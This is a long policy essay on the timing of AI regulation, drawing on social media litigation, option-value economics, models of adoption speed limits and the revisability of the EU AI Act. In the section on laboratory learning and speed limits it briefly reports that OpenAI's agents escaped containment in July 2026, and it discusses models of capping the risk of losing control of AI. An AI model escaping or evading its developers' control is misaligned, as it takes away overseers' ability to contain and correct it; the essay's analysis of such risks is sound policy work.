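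Even this example has a weakness, because the European Union adopted a general data protection law in 1995 and Europeans still ended up on the same platforms with much the same advertising. Weak enforcement may explain that, and Europe had little control over how American companies designed their products. But a US privacy law would also have needed a regulator with the money and authority to enforce it.

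The claim that lawmakers missed an easy chance to regulate social media early is plausible for privacy in the United States, but it depends on hindsight for recommendation algorithms, endless scrolling and the other features at issue in recent lawsuits.

### What late regulation has achieved

Sean Evins, who worked with governments on behalf of Twitter and Meta, makes an entrenchment argument that regulators started too late. By the time they tried, he writes, the platforms were "too big, too embedded, too essential" (Evins (2025), in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution*). He published this in October 2025, just before a year in which courts and governments imposed more on the platforms than ever before.

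| Measure | Date | Maximum penalty or amount | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Fully applied since February 2024 | 6% of worldwide turnover | €120 million fine against X in December 2025 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Law since October 2023; child safety duties since July 2025 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Age checks on many sites |
| Australia's under-16 restriction | In force since December 10, 2025 | A$49.5 million | About 4.7 million accounts removed or restricted by January 2026 |
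| New Mexico's case against Meta | Jury verdict in March 2026; judge's order in August | $942 million in total | Ordered changes for young users; Meta said it would appeal |
| Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict in March 2026 | $6 million for one plaintiff | Both companies appealed |
| States' settlement with Meta | August 2026 | Up to $17.1 billion | Limits on teenagers' use and an outside auditor |

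The results in the table mostly describe what governments and companies did, not whether children are better off. A 15-year-old whose account is removed may open another with a false age. In Britain, downloads of virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days of the new age checks.

The American cases offer the best test of the consequences of late control. Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories less than ten days into a federal trial. The settlement guarantees the states about $12 billion, roughly ten weeks of Meta's 2025 profit. Changes for users under 18 include a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can adjust, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and no push notifications during school hours (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). Meta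 must also hide "like" counts from teenagers by default and build a system to estimate users' ages (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

Meta can make most of these changes through software updates, which is far easier than replacing one of Collingridge's power stations. Hiding a "like" count was still easy in 2026, as it would have been in 2012. But by then the business that depended on keeping people online had become entrenched, along with the lawyers and lobbyists it could pay for.

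The settlement also shows that Meta still had plenty of bargaining power. Bansal and Hendrix report that it does not restrict infinite scroll and that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding. Meta must pay the remaining roughly $5 billion and tighten its own limits only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Employees of AI companies similarly said that no company wants to slow down alone.

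Older laws also made late control harder. New Mexico sued under a consumer protection law from 1970, and the jury found 75,000 violations, ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been $3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Including the $567 million the judge added in August, Meta owed less than six days' profit.

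Judge Bryan Biedscheid also declined to order Meta to change its algorithms, because such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment (The Piñon Post, *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund*, 2026). In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyers worked around Section 230 by suing over design features such as autoplay instead of what users had posted (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Some observers thought the settlement terms Meta accepted would have failed a constitutional challenge if a legislature or court had imposed them (Jackson, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, 2026).

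Much of the difficulty therefore came from a law that Congress had passed early and from First Amendment limits that would have applied whenever Congress acted. Social media regulation passed in 2006 might have faced the same constitutional challenge with weaker evidence to support it.

Congress has also struggled to pass a new law. A Senate committee unanimously approved Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act in August 2026 (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The House had passed its own bill in June. The two chambers disagreed over whether platforms should have a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Roll Call 2026, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*). Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the Senate bill in October (Charles 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal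 Online Censorship Legislation*). In mid-November, senators were still hoping to attach online safety rules to the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

Industry lobbying may explain some of this delay, but so may sincere disagreement about speech and liability, which ITIF expects at any date.

### The dispute over harm

People who say regulation came too late usually assume that social media has badly harmed teenagers. Biedscheid found that Meta's features contributed to higher rates of depression, anxiety, self-harm and eating disorders in New Mexico. Researchers are more divided. In May 2023 the US surgeon general warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. That December, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing research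 did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Both conclusions can be right, because a product can badly hurt some teenagers without much effect on the average.

The trials might have helped to settle the question, but most of the companies have paid to avoid them. Courts have combined more than 6,000 cases into two large groups and chosen some as "bellwethers", test cases used to gauge how juries react and what the other claims are worth. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more of these have settled than reached trial. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Bansal that the settlements defeat the purpose of bellwethers because "we still don't get the data that we need". Gregory Dickinson, also a law professor, said the companies had decent defenses because it is hard for a plaintiff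 to show that one feature caused her harm.

Two decades of experience with billions of users have produced little agreement about the damage from social media, which is awkward for both sides of the AI debate. People who want early laws can't treat that damage as fully measured, while people who want to wait for better knowledge have to explain why so much experience didn't produce more agreement. It didn't partly because the companies held much of the evidence, which is a decent argument for early disclosure laws.

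### How closely AI resembles social media

Schneier and Sanders make the best case that AI is comparable to social media. They name five traits that made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They expected companies to put ads in chatbot conversations, where a user may not be able to tell a good recommendation from a paid one. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, though it said the ads would not influence the answers. Schneier and Sanders also expected people to find it hard to switch AI personal assistants, because a new one would have to learn their habits from scratch.

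Some supporters of AI legislation thought in early 2024 that it was "not too late" to regulate AI. But ChatGPT has gained users faster than Facebook did. Facebook took eight years to reach a billion monthly users, while OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. The early window for consumer chatbots may therefore already have closed.

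But AI users may be less locked in than social media users. Somebody who leaves Facebook loses touch with friends who stay, and Schneier and Sanders say it is impossibly hard to get everyone to move at once. A chatbot is just as useful if none of its user's friends have an account, so a user can leave without persuading anyone else to, although losing a personalized assistant would be annoying.

The **number of developers** also gives mixed evidence. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, point out that the technology giants had failed to turn their huge stores of data into a lead over startups such as OpenAI and Midjourney. That counts against the prediction that the old platforms would take over AI. But training a frontier model has become so expensive that few companies can try it. A small group of developers means weak competition, but it is easier to regulate than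 thousands of websites, at least until somebody releases a powerful model for anyone to download.

The comparison fails for frontier AI laws on **visibility of harm**. Social media's harms built up gradually among millions of people, so even now it is hard to prove what caused them. People would quickly notice a catastrophe of the kind the Illinois law covers, but it might be the first clear warning, and no settlement would repair the damage. Four of the five traits that Schneier and Sanders describe concern how companies treat customers and competitors, and the fifth, virality, concerns false or inflammatory posts. None concerns weapons or loss of control, so a legislator who wants to regulate those has to argue from other evidence.

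Evins comes closer to a frontier argument when he writes about electricity. Companies are putting AI into systems that balance power grids and forecast outages, and he worries that such a system might favor factories over homes during a shortage and that nobody could override it. He writes that harmful choices are nearly impossible to reverse "once embedded at scale." Power grids change slowly, so this is a better example of entrenchment than anything on Facebook. But it would justify rules for grid operators as much as for AI developers.

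AI is changing faster than social media did, so any particular rule for AI is riskier than one for social media. The House's 2006 bill was out of date within about three years, and an AI rule written with the same foresight might be out of date within months.

AI most resembles social media in its **political spending**, which has grown faster. Facebook reported spending about $200,000 on federal lobbying in 2009, five years after it launched. In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT launched, AI investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Schneier and Sanders warned that technology firms use their wealth to block meaningful legislation, and this money gives AI companies the means to do so much earlier. But the industry is divided, and Anthropic wants stricter rules.

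### The competition version of the lesson

Competition regulators say they let Google and Facebook become dominant before intervening. Many therefore favor acting early on AI, hoping to prevent "irreversible tipping", where customers gather around one company until rivals can't recover (Tyagi, 2025, in *Decoding Competition Concerns in Generative AI*).

*Regulating Competition in Generative AI*, a law article from May 2024, examines whether the comparison with platforms justifies regulating generative AI so early. In January 2024, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider bringing generative AI under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for dominant platforms. The article calls this "serious regulatory zeal" for a technology that had been widely used for little more than a year. It considers separately whether the AI market is heading toward a few dominant platforms, when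 regulators should act, and whether existing competition law is enough. Separating these questions is more useful than asking whether AI "is" social media, because their answers can differ. For example, a market might be heading toward dominance slowly enough for existing competition law to handle it.

Compass Lexecon (2026), an economic consultancy, writes that AI seems to offer regulators a "second go" after their slow response to the first platforms, but warns that the parallel is inexact. Some problems are familiar, such as a dominant platform refusing access to a rival, while others are new, such as algorithms that learn to keep prices high together. It thinks the most difficult cases may be new problems that look familiar.

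The Digital Markets Act shows how a lesson from one technology can fit the next one badly. Lawmakers wrote it for search engines, app stores and social networks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The DMA’s AI Dilemma* argues that it may cover AI that a dominant platform adds to its existing services, but does not clearly reach a separate AI company. A European regulator may therefore have firmer powers over an AI assistant inside Google's search engine than over ChatGPT. In its first review of the law, the Commission decided that the law was adaptable enough and proposed no amendments.

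## When acting early costs less than waiting

Congress made two opposite mistakes with the internet. It never passed a general privacy law when doing so would have been easier, and it passed Section 230 so early that it has hardly managed to correct it since. To avoid both mistakes with AI, legislators need a way to compare the harm each could do. Economists have worked on this kind of problem since the 1970s, when they were studying whether to develop wild land.

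### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions that permanently destroy part of the natural environment. An owner who preserves a valley this year can still develop it next year, but can't get it back after developing it. If people will know more by next year about what the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. He claimed that somebody who expects to learn more will take a less irreversible position today, and Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for this in an experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*.

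Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the arithmetic with two planners. The first works out the average benefit of developing the valley and the average benefit of preserving it, then commits to the larger. The second waits for the facts and then picks whichever choice is better. Option value is the difference between their expected results:

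option value = average result of choosing after the facts are in − result of the choice that looks best on average

The value of information can't be negative, because a planner who learns the facts is free to ignore them. It is zero if no fact could change the decision, so a planner who would do the same thing regardless gains nothing by waiting to learn more.

Option value is a reason for caution, but other reasons can outweigh it. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) answer a critic by quoting Arrow and Fisher's statement that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits" of an action. If the reduced benefits are still larger than the costs, an owner deciding whether to build should build now.

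A technology can destroy option value by spreading. Once hospitals have reorganized their work around an AI system, they can't cheaply go back if they learn it is harmful. A rigid law can also destroy option value, because companies can't recover what they spent to comply and the legislature may never repeal it.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows that irreversibility can favor either waiting or acting early. A power company that has to install pollution scrubbers can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, which is a reason to act early. In Pindyck's basic model, the more uncertain future damage is, the worse it must look before a government should adopt a policy.

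This argument for waiting on AI depends on the basic model's assumption that a policy is permanent and that the government commits to its entire cost when it adopts the policy. If legislators can easily narrow or repeal a law, they have much less reason to wait.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and ignores any harm AI does before people know whether it is seriously harmful. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that it is, in which case bringing it under control late would cost 60. An early rule costs 10 and makes late control unnecessary. If AI proves harmless, a rigid early rule costs another 15 because it keeps blocking useful products, while a revisable one costs another 2. A disclosure law costs 2 and cuts the cost of late control to 40, because officials already understand what they need to control.

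| Choice | Calculation at a 0.3 chance of harm | Expected cost at 0.3 | Expected cost at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.3 × 60 | 18 | 6 |
| Rigid early rule | 10 + 0.7 × 15 | 20.5 | 23.5 |
| Revisable early rule | 10 + 0.7 × 2 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| Disclosure law | 2 + 0.3 × 40 | 14 | 6 |

At a 0.3 chance of harm, an early rule is either the best choice or the worst one, depending only on how much it costs to correct. Revisability is worth 9.1 here, nearly as much as the rule itself costs, but only if the rule is as easy to correct as expected. If correcting it turned out to cost 6 instead of 2, the disclosure law would cost less overall, and if correcting it cost 12, waiting would also cost less.

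The cheapest option also depends on the chance of harm. Waiting is cheapest when that chance is below 0.1, the disclosure law when it is between 0.1 and about 0.24, and the revisable rule when it is higher. The rigid rule costs less than waiting only when the chance of harm is above one in three, and it never costs less than the revisable rule. So two legislators could agree on every cost in the table and still vote differently because one thinks serious harm is twice as likely as the other does.

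The disclosure law justifies its cost of 2 only if it lowers the cost of late control. At a 0.3 chance of harm, it has to save about 7, and at 0.1 it has to save the full 20. If officials file the reports and do nothing with them, the law only adds 2 to the cost of waiting.

Two of the assumptions are questionable. One ignores early harm, which makes waiting look better than it is. If a harmful AI did just 10 worth of damage before the government controlled it, waiting would cost 21, more than even the rigid rule. Catastrophic damage would far exceed every other number in the table.

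The other assumption, that the early rule works, makes acting early look better than it is. An early rule can miss the real harm, as a motoring law built around dust would have. If the revisable rule has only an even chance of addressing the real harm, and the government must pay for late control when it fails, the rule costs 20.4, more than waiting. Its advantage over a disclosure law is even smaller and disappears once its chance of missing the harm exceeds about one in seven.

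### How regulators learn

In the example, the truth about AI arrives by itself whatever the government does. Economists who have modeled AI regulation disagree mainly about this.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, come closest to the example. They imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, and if it does, some industries won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely, no matter how few industries have adopted the technology.

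"Regulating Transformative Technologies" finds that society should adopt a risky new technology slowly at first and speed up as it grows more confident. The paper's example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years before it arrives. When it does, half the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times what an industry produces. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

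Acemoglu and Lensman reach the counterintuitive conclusion that a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of their total value. When the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt it sooner.

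In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The remedy could be a tax on each industry's use of it, or what Acemoglu and Lensman call a sandbox, in which low-risk industries may adopt freely while the most dangerous ones must wait. The EU uses the word differently. Acemoglu and Lensman think these policies should change as society learns more about the risks. They also warn that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the numbers, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations and a poor basis for a timetable.

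Gans (2024) objects in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people often learn what a technology does by using it. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people who adopt AI in the first period. If people can later stop using it, society should adopt it at once unless the outlook is very bad. This holds even when the expected harm is somewhat larger than the expected benefit, because a temporary loss is worth accepting to learn what a regulator could not learn by keeping AI off the market.

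His results depend on whether people can reverse adoption and on whether the regulator initially expects more benefit than harm. The table compares each case with one in which nobody can learn anything.

| Source of knowledge | If people can stop using AI | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Adopt faster | An optimistic regulator goes slower; a pessimistic one may go faster |
| Laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | An optimistic regulator goes slower; a pessimistic one doesn't change |

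Fisher and Hanemann had discussed the same distinction in 1985. An oil company can find out whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling. But biologists can study a forest's plants for medical uses without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second case was often more relevant to the environment, but said that only evidence could settle the question. They added that even when using a resource does provide information, a little use may provide nearly as much as a lot. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

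Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Researchers can measure in a laboratory whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and releasing the model to find out would be reckless. But laboratory tests can't show how chatbots will affect a generation of schoolchildren. Gans makes this point about social media, where a new algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once millions use it. This suggests that the case for restricting first is stronger for the dangers the frontier AI laws address than for most consumer uses.

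Laboratory learning isn't always safe either, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

### Speed limits and the value of a delay

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning at once. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gains more than society if the technology turns out well or loses less if it turns out badly. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants.

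They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The limit caps how far the technology may advance in each period, and the regulator raises or holds it as evidence comes in. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway through. A company that knows something alarming can still go slower than the limit, and the regulator benefits from that caution.

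The speed limit Amodei proposed in November has a similar form, since an agency could tighten it. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof does not support a wait of 60 or 90 days in particular. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. They also wrote in June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

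In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026) examines the value of the time gained by a speed limit on AI development. He considers a government that promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay no milestone by more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

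His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies move at full speed and take 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI that dominates the top experts. To get under the cap, safety research would have to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. That takes at least 17.2 months even with every chip devoted to safety, and the deadline allows 30 months for everything. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

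The delay is worthwhile if research is productive enough. In one version, a company first puts all its computing power into safety. Its computing power grows in the meantime, so it can then develop its models at the normal pace with a smaller share and use the rest for more safety work. Li Gan calculates that this could reduce the risk from 75% to 8%, while customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI over five years. These results are for one scenario, and he doesn't present them as forecasts.

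The practical lesson is that a delay is worth little unless somebody uses it well. That was also the weakness of the state-law moratorium.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should use the time to build up their own ability to regulate. They admit that acting too early can lock in badly designed rules, but a government can hire experts and gather information without making any rules. In the worked example, this would make late control easier, as a disclosure law would. They assume that AI could transform society, so their argument won't persuade people who doubt that.

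### Collingridge's advice and five tests for a law

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume they might be wrong and to favor decisions that are easy to correct. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve his dilemma. A decision is easy to correct, in his sense, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it without much delay or expense. He also advised keeping other options open and preferring systems that still work tolerably when forecasts are wrong. He was mostly writing about technologies such as power stations, but the advice applies just as well to laws.

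Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give similar advice for AI. They want governments to be able to act early, as in a pandemic, when closing a border helps much less after the disease has spread. But they also want governments to adapt the rules to new information.

Almost any sponsor will say that a bill is flexible. Five questions, drawn from Collingridge's advice and the economics, make the claim easier to check:

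1. Who can change the law, and how fast?
2. Is there a date by which somebody must review it or let it expire?
3. Does it produce information that could show it is mistaken?
4. What have officials actually changed so far?
5. What does it stop people from doing later?

Agencies can usually move faster than legislatures, but only within the limits the legislature sets, such as the age limit in the children's privacy law. Measures that are easy to change are also easy to revoke. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was about as easy to change as a binding measure can be, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, prompted by an election rather than a discovery about AI.

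Busy legislators rarely reopen a law unless it sets a date for doing so. A review clause requires somebody to re-examine the law by a set date, but may produce only a report that nobody acts on. A sunset clause is stronger because the law ends unless the legislature renews it. That protects the public from an obsolete rule, but it also lets an industry get rid of a good one by blocking a single vote. Some temporary laws also become permanent, as the 1998 ban on internet taxes did.

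The information has to be able to show that a law is too strict as well as too weak. Incident reports can show that it is too weak, but they provide little evidence of whether it is too strict. To judge that, officials would need to know what companies spend on compliance and which products they gave up. It also helps to decide in advance what findings would lead to a change in the law. Kolt and colleagues compared four prominent AI frameworks, from the United States, China and the EU, and found that none specified this. They don't necessarily consider the omission a defect, because nobody can list every contingency. But if legislators can't name any finding that would lead them to change the law, they probably don't expect to change it.

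The question about actual changes matters because a legislature may have the power to amend a law but rarely use it. Congress can amend Section 230 at any time, but it rarely has. A new law has no record of amendments, so the best evidence is how the same legislature has treated similar laws. It also matters whether those changes made the laws stricter or looser, because a legislature that only adds duties will not correct an unnecessary one.

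Repealing a law may not restore the options it removed. If a licensing requirement drives small developers out of business, there may be nobody left to come back. Gans also worries that the market may settle on one design for AI, leaving regulators with no safer alternative when its harms appear. He suggests public funding for designs that few companies are pursuing.

Having no law can remove options as well, since nobody can recall a dangerous model that a company has already released for download.

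## How far the EU AI Act can be, and has been, revised

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission update some of its rules for general-purpose models without a new law, because its drafters expected those models to change. The Commission can change the most important number in those rules in as little as three months, but by April 2026, 20 months after the Act entered into force, it had not committed to doing so. The largest revision of the Act so far went through the full legislative procedure and mostly postponed duties for other kinds of AI.

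### Who can change the rules

Under Article 51, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents. Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model is an exception.

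| Change | Who decides | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the strictest duties to one model below 10²⁵ | Commission | A decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel |
| Raise or lower the threshold | Commission | A delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| Update a code of practice | The code's drafters, with the Commission assessing the result | No legislation, but companies choose whether to sign |
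| Change the duties, the dates or the scope of the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Full legislative procedure |

The Commission can designate a model of any size if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). This power over single models is meant to fill the most obvious gap in a compute threshold.

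The Commission's power over the threshold is broader. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, so this duty is hard to enforce.

Under Article 97, either Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time. The process is still much quicker than ordinary legislation. The Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

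### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. If better methods reduce the computation needed for it by the same factor every year, then:

compute needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ (yearly factor)ᵗ

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ operations will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. After three years it will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. The factor of three is only an illustration, because the real rate is uncertain and differs between tasks.

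| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years | After three years | Time until the capability drops below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the presumption stops covering the capability in less than three and a half years.

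Developers keep using more computation for their largest models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. A fixed computation threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. It also misses smaller models that can do what only the largest could do a few years earlier.

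The Commission cannot solve both problems with a single new threshold. To cover the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as training runs grow. They were growing about fourfold a year in 2024, and at that pace the threshold would have to rise from 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years. To cover every model with a given dangerous ability, the Commission should cut the threshold to a third of its level each year, which would bring it to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, or 1/144 of the first figure.

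The Act's definition supports raising the compute threshold, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a model that can help someone make a deadly pathogen is still dangerous after newer models surpass it. If such a model fell below the threshold, the Commission could designate it individually, but would have to find it first, because the developer would have no duty to notify the Commission.

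### The Commission's hesitation over the threshold

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September.

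LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. As Bertuzzi noted, the Commission still had not committed to a change two months later, although experts and governments had urged one. At the threefold rate, the computation needed for a given capability would have fallen about sixfold between the Act's entry into force and April 2026.

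The Commission has an understandable reason to hesitate. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, and a company that designed a model to stay under the threshold would have a fair complaint if the Commission lowered it halfway through the run. Bertuzzi describes this as a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability. But the Commission could reduce that conflict by announcing changes a year ahead, or by publishing what evidence would lead it to make a change.

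The same February list set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that ruled the work out for 2026. That work may matter more than a new threshold, which would only change the cutoff for computation. Better criteria would help officials recognize a dangerous model however little computation its developer had used.

### The code of practice

The Commission had more success with the code of practice for general-purpose models, which it published in July 2025, weeks before the duties began to apply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the voluntary code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

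A code can change without a vote in Parliament, so it is a good place for details that will soon be out of date, such as how to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. France, Germany and Italy made a similar point in 2023 when they proposed codes in place of binding rules. The Act instead uses a code to fill in the binding rules, so Meta, which did not sign, still has the same legal duties as the companies that did.

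Article 56(6) originally allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying a law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Future updates to a code will need one step fewer, but the Commission can no longer use an implementing act to give a good code more force.

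### The Digital Omnibus

That regulation is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council had reached a deal on May 7. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The original Act drew 49 abstentions.

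| Part of the Act | Original rule | Rule after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Duties from August 2, 2026 | Duties from December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from August 2, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2028 |
| National sandboxes | Open by August 2, 2026 | Open by August 2, 2027 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development, with no guaranteed level |
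| AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026, if made for this purpose or lacking reasonable safeguards |
| Threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | No change |

The Omnibus took effect six days before the main high-risk duties were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council explained that the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies. These delays made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

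Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the Commission preferred to keep the compute threshold out of the Omnibus. This was reasonable, since the Commission could change the threshold by delegated act, and including it in a broad bill would have opened it to political bargaining. That reason no longer applies now that the Omnibus is finished.

### Whether the delays show flexibility or failure

A supporter of early legislation can point to the Omnibus as proof that the Act is flexible. The EU learned that the standards would not be ready and postponed the dates in about eight months, before most companies had to comply. It also tightened the law when a new harm appeared, banning "nudification" tools after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

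Critics say the Act never worked. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. On this view, the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and delaying the requirements by 16 months doesn't solve that problem.

Raposo's criticism is a little too harsh, because the Omnibus made substantive corrections. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that merely makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as high-risk unless its failure would endanger somebody. It also gave the Commission power to drop duties that duplicate equally strict product laws. But most of the requirements for high-risk systems are still in the Act, and companies that prepared for the 2026 deadline had already spent money doing so.

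The delay is also weaker evidence about foresight than it looks, because most of the postponed duties concern familiar harms, while the rules for general-purpose models, which Parliament added in a hurry, were not postponed. One likely reason is that the general-purpose rules needed only a code and a single office in Brussels, while the high-risk rules needed technical standards and working authorities in 27 countries. The general-purpose rules may also be less demanding.

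Under Article 111, the high-risk duties don't cover systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to sell hiring software that may never have to meet the rules. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, but a private employer can keep using an old system. This should worry supporters of the early-window argument, because the delay lets more harmful practices become entrenched, which the EU legislated early to prevent.

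The Omnibus is good evidence that the EU can postpone a rule, but only modest evidence that it can correct one. Correcting a rule requires legislators to agree on what is wrong with it, while postponing it requires them to agree only that something isn't ready. If the standards arrive and the duties begin in December 2027, the delay will look like a sensible adjustment. A second postponement would make Raposo's view much harder to rebut.

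### Scheduled reviews and sandboxes

Article 112 is the Act's main review clause. It requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the AI Office, the department that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI, by August 2, 2028. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that.

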